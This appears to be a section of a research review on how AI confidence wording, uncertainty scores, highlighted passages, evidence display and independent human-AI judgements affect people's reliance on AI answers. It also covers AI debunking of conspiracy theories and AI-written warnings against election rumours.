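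The researchers then had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when its wording was more certain. To simulate a model that always chose the appropriate wording, the researchers kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This supports Yona and colleagues' proposal that models should express their internal uncertainty.

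However, when people had to answer the questions themselves, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make them more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. A voter who doubts a polling address, by contrast, can check it with the county.

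The same hedge can also have different effects in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three pairs of languages. Participants saw a difficult geography question and the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose between relying on the answer and looking it up. The researchers multiplied how often people relied on confident wording by how often GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong:

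| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but people were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, probably because hedging is common in ordinary Japanese speech. The extra hedging was therefore not necessarily safer. The risk estimates are rough because the error rates come from a multiple-choice exam, not from the geography questions.

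Leaving out expressions of confidence also affects how much people rely on an answer. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on a plain "The answer is…" even more than on emphatic wording, so a chatbot whose answers never express doubt may get as much trust as one whose answers express certainty.

Mild doubt may make an answer more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra et al., 2025), 304 Americans rated factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone changed their beliefs the most. Very confident responses also shifted ratings but led fewer people to change sides. When the AI sounded unsure, people were more likely to move away from its position, often because they had misunderstood which side it was on. A moderate hedge might therefore not stop people from believing a detailed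 false answer.

### Scores, highlighted passages and evidence

A chatbot could avoid some ambiguity by showing its confidence as a number or by marking the doubtful parts of an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested both with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions. The AI got four of them wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

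None of the formats reliably improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer links, so they relied more on the AI's own uncertainty. Scores for each step and the score for the whole answer both lowered people's confidence in their own answers, but neither made them agree with the AI more. The formats used different methods to measure uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences.

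People may have agreed more with the shaded answers because the unshaded words looked reliable. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring parts of an answer, warns that readers may assume someone has checked any text that isn't highlighted. The danger is greatest for errors that a model repeats every time, because they may not be highlighted.

Highlighting worked better in an experiment where the marks were very accurate. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people AI-written answers about fictional company documents, then quiz questions. Participants could open the documents to check.

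| What people saw | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and an explanation | 86.9% |

Participants tended to rank the versions with more information as more useful, but adding explanations did not measurably improve accuracy. These rankings therefore don't reliably show what helps people.

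GPT-5 produced the highlights by comparing each sentence with the documents. It marked all 104 contradicted or unsupported sentences and only 19 supported ones. That is far better than most measures of a model's own confidence, but it depended on having the right documents. In a small additional test, people did worse when the researchers deliberately made the highlights wrong.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied a task closer to judging false news. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents. Participants had to decide whether to use each verdict or do more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones.

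They also used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty scores and 47% of those with low scores. The researchers had chosen the examples so that verdicts with high scores were no more likely to be correct than those with low scores. People followed the scores anyway, so a badly calibrated score could mislead them. Some scores were also confusing. The system judged one claim false "with 31% certainty", which a reader might reasonably take to mean that the claim was probably true. The score was calculated from entropy and was not the probability that the verdict was right.

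Explaining in words why the AI was uncertain did not significantly change how often people used its verdicts. Participants said they relied on the evidence for 68% of their decisions and on the certainty score for 31%. Almost two-thirds opened both evidence documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, only about 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. Putting the evidence beside the verdict may encourage more checking than a better description of the model's uncertainty would.

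### Judging the claim before seeing the AI's answer

A newsroom could have a person and a model judge each claim separately, instead of asking the person to evaluate the model's advice. If they agree, the newsroom accepts their verdict. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the model's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with ordinary AI advice, using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and recognizing deepfakes, and one dataset used DeVerna and colleagues' headlines.

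Separate judgements were more accurate in all ten sets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. The advantage came from how the two methods handled disagreements:

| When the AI disagreed with the first person | Correct final decision with AI advice | Correct final decision with a second person |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their original answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. The second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, supported the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, the gains outweighed the losses.

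If people are right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the method's accuracy is:

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 − *h*)

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two terms cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person chooses correctly. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the method is right about 83% of the time, better than either alone. If people are right only 51% of the time, the method is right about 66% of the time, well below the AI's 80%. The researchers found a similar weakness with fake hotel reviews, which people could barely distinguish from real ones. There, advice with an explanation beat separate judgements in three of the conditions tested.

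The assumption that people and models make independent errors may also fail for false news. If a person and a model have both learned the same myth, they will agree, and the second person will never see the claim. The method is more expensive too, because it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Some of its advantage may come simply from adding another person's judgement.

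A newsroom could use this method without any measure of the model's confidence. It would be harder to use in a chatbot, because someone who asks where to vote usually has no answer of their own to compare.

### Conspiracy theories about unfolding events

AI has corrected false beliefs more successfully when researchers told it what to argue against. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, within days of both the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 1,514 participants held conspiratorial views about one of these events. They either discussed their theory with an AI instructed to debunk it, read a list of known facts, or talked to an AI about something unrelated.

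Compared with the unrelated conversation, debunking lowered belief in the participant's theory by 7.0 points out of 100 after the Trump shooting and by 7.5 after Kirk's death. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points. These effects are smaller than the roughly 12-point reductions in the earlier GPT-4o experiments on conspiracy theories, although those experiments had different participants and comparison groups.

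Almost nothing was known about the Trump gunman's motives, so the AI had little evidence to cite. It relied less on facts and logic than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and put more emphasis on the need for caution while information was incomplete. It also asked more questions and encouraged people to use credible sources. People became less convinced of their theory, but their trust in the official explanation did not rise significantly. After Kirk's death, when more was known, debunking raised trust in the official explanation compared with the unrelated conversation.

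The evidence for lasting effects is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police caught another gunman near him. Compared with the other participants, people who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden. In the later experiment, debunking had no significant effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan, though it lowered general conspiracy beliefs by 3.3 points.

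Self-monitoring played no clear part in these results. The AI had instructions to reduce belief in the theory, so it might have argued the same way if the theory had later turned out to be true. Its remarks about missing information described gaps in the public record, and the researchers did not test whether those remarks reflected the model's own uncertainty.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI reduced belief in false news but did not give people lasting skill at recognizing it. The study has the same limitation, since one of its prompts told the AI beforehand that the headline was false.

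### Warning voters before they read an election rumour

In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write short articles warning voters about five false rumours, including claims of hacking and widespread fraud. In August 2024, 4,293 registered US voters read one of these warnings or an unrelated article about remote work. They then read an article from the right-wing site Breitbart that promoted the rumour.

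| Average belief in the rumour (0 to 10) | Before | After the Breitbart article |
|---|---|---|
| Read the unrelated article | 4.89 | 5.32 |
| Read Claude's warning | 4.85 | 4.78 |

The warning mainly stopped the Breitbart article from persuading people. Its effect on belief in the rumour was smaller a week later but still significant. The warning also raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.19 points, but that gain was no longer significant after a week. The results were similar for Republicans, Democrats and independents.

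*Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) reports that warnings Claude wrote without additional human review worked no worse than reviewed ones. That comparison is fairly weak because the two sets of warnings dealt with different rumours. People had also refined the instructions Claude used for both sets.

Shortly before the 2024 election, Linegar and colleagues ran a second experiment with 5,432 voters, comparing an AI-written article with a chatbot that presented the same information. Both reduced belief in the rumours, and the effect was still visible after the election. The chatbot was not clearly better, although only a tenth of participants were assigned an article, so the study could have missed a small difference. An article is also cheaper to provide.

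In the August experiment, the accuracy of the warnings depended more on people and outside sources than on self-monitoring. The researchers chose the false rumours and gave Claude facts from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, so Claude did not have to work out which claims were false. They also did not measure Claude's confidence. The agency's page is no longer available, so anyone repeating the method will need another reliable source.

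Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* reports that the team is now working with state officials on chatbots that answer from each state's laws and procedures. Self-monitoring could be more useful there, because voters will sometimes ask about things the documents don't cover. The chatbot would then have to detect that it lacked the answer and send the voter to an election office. The experiments with prepared warnings did not test this.
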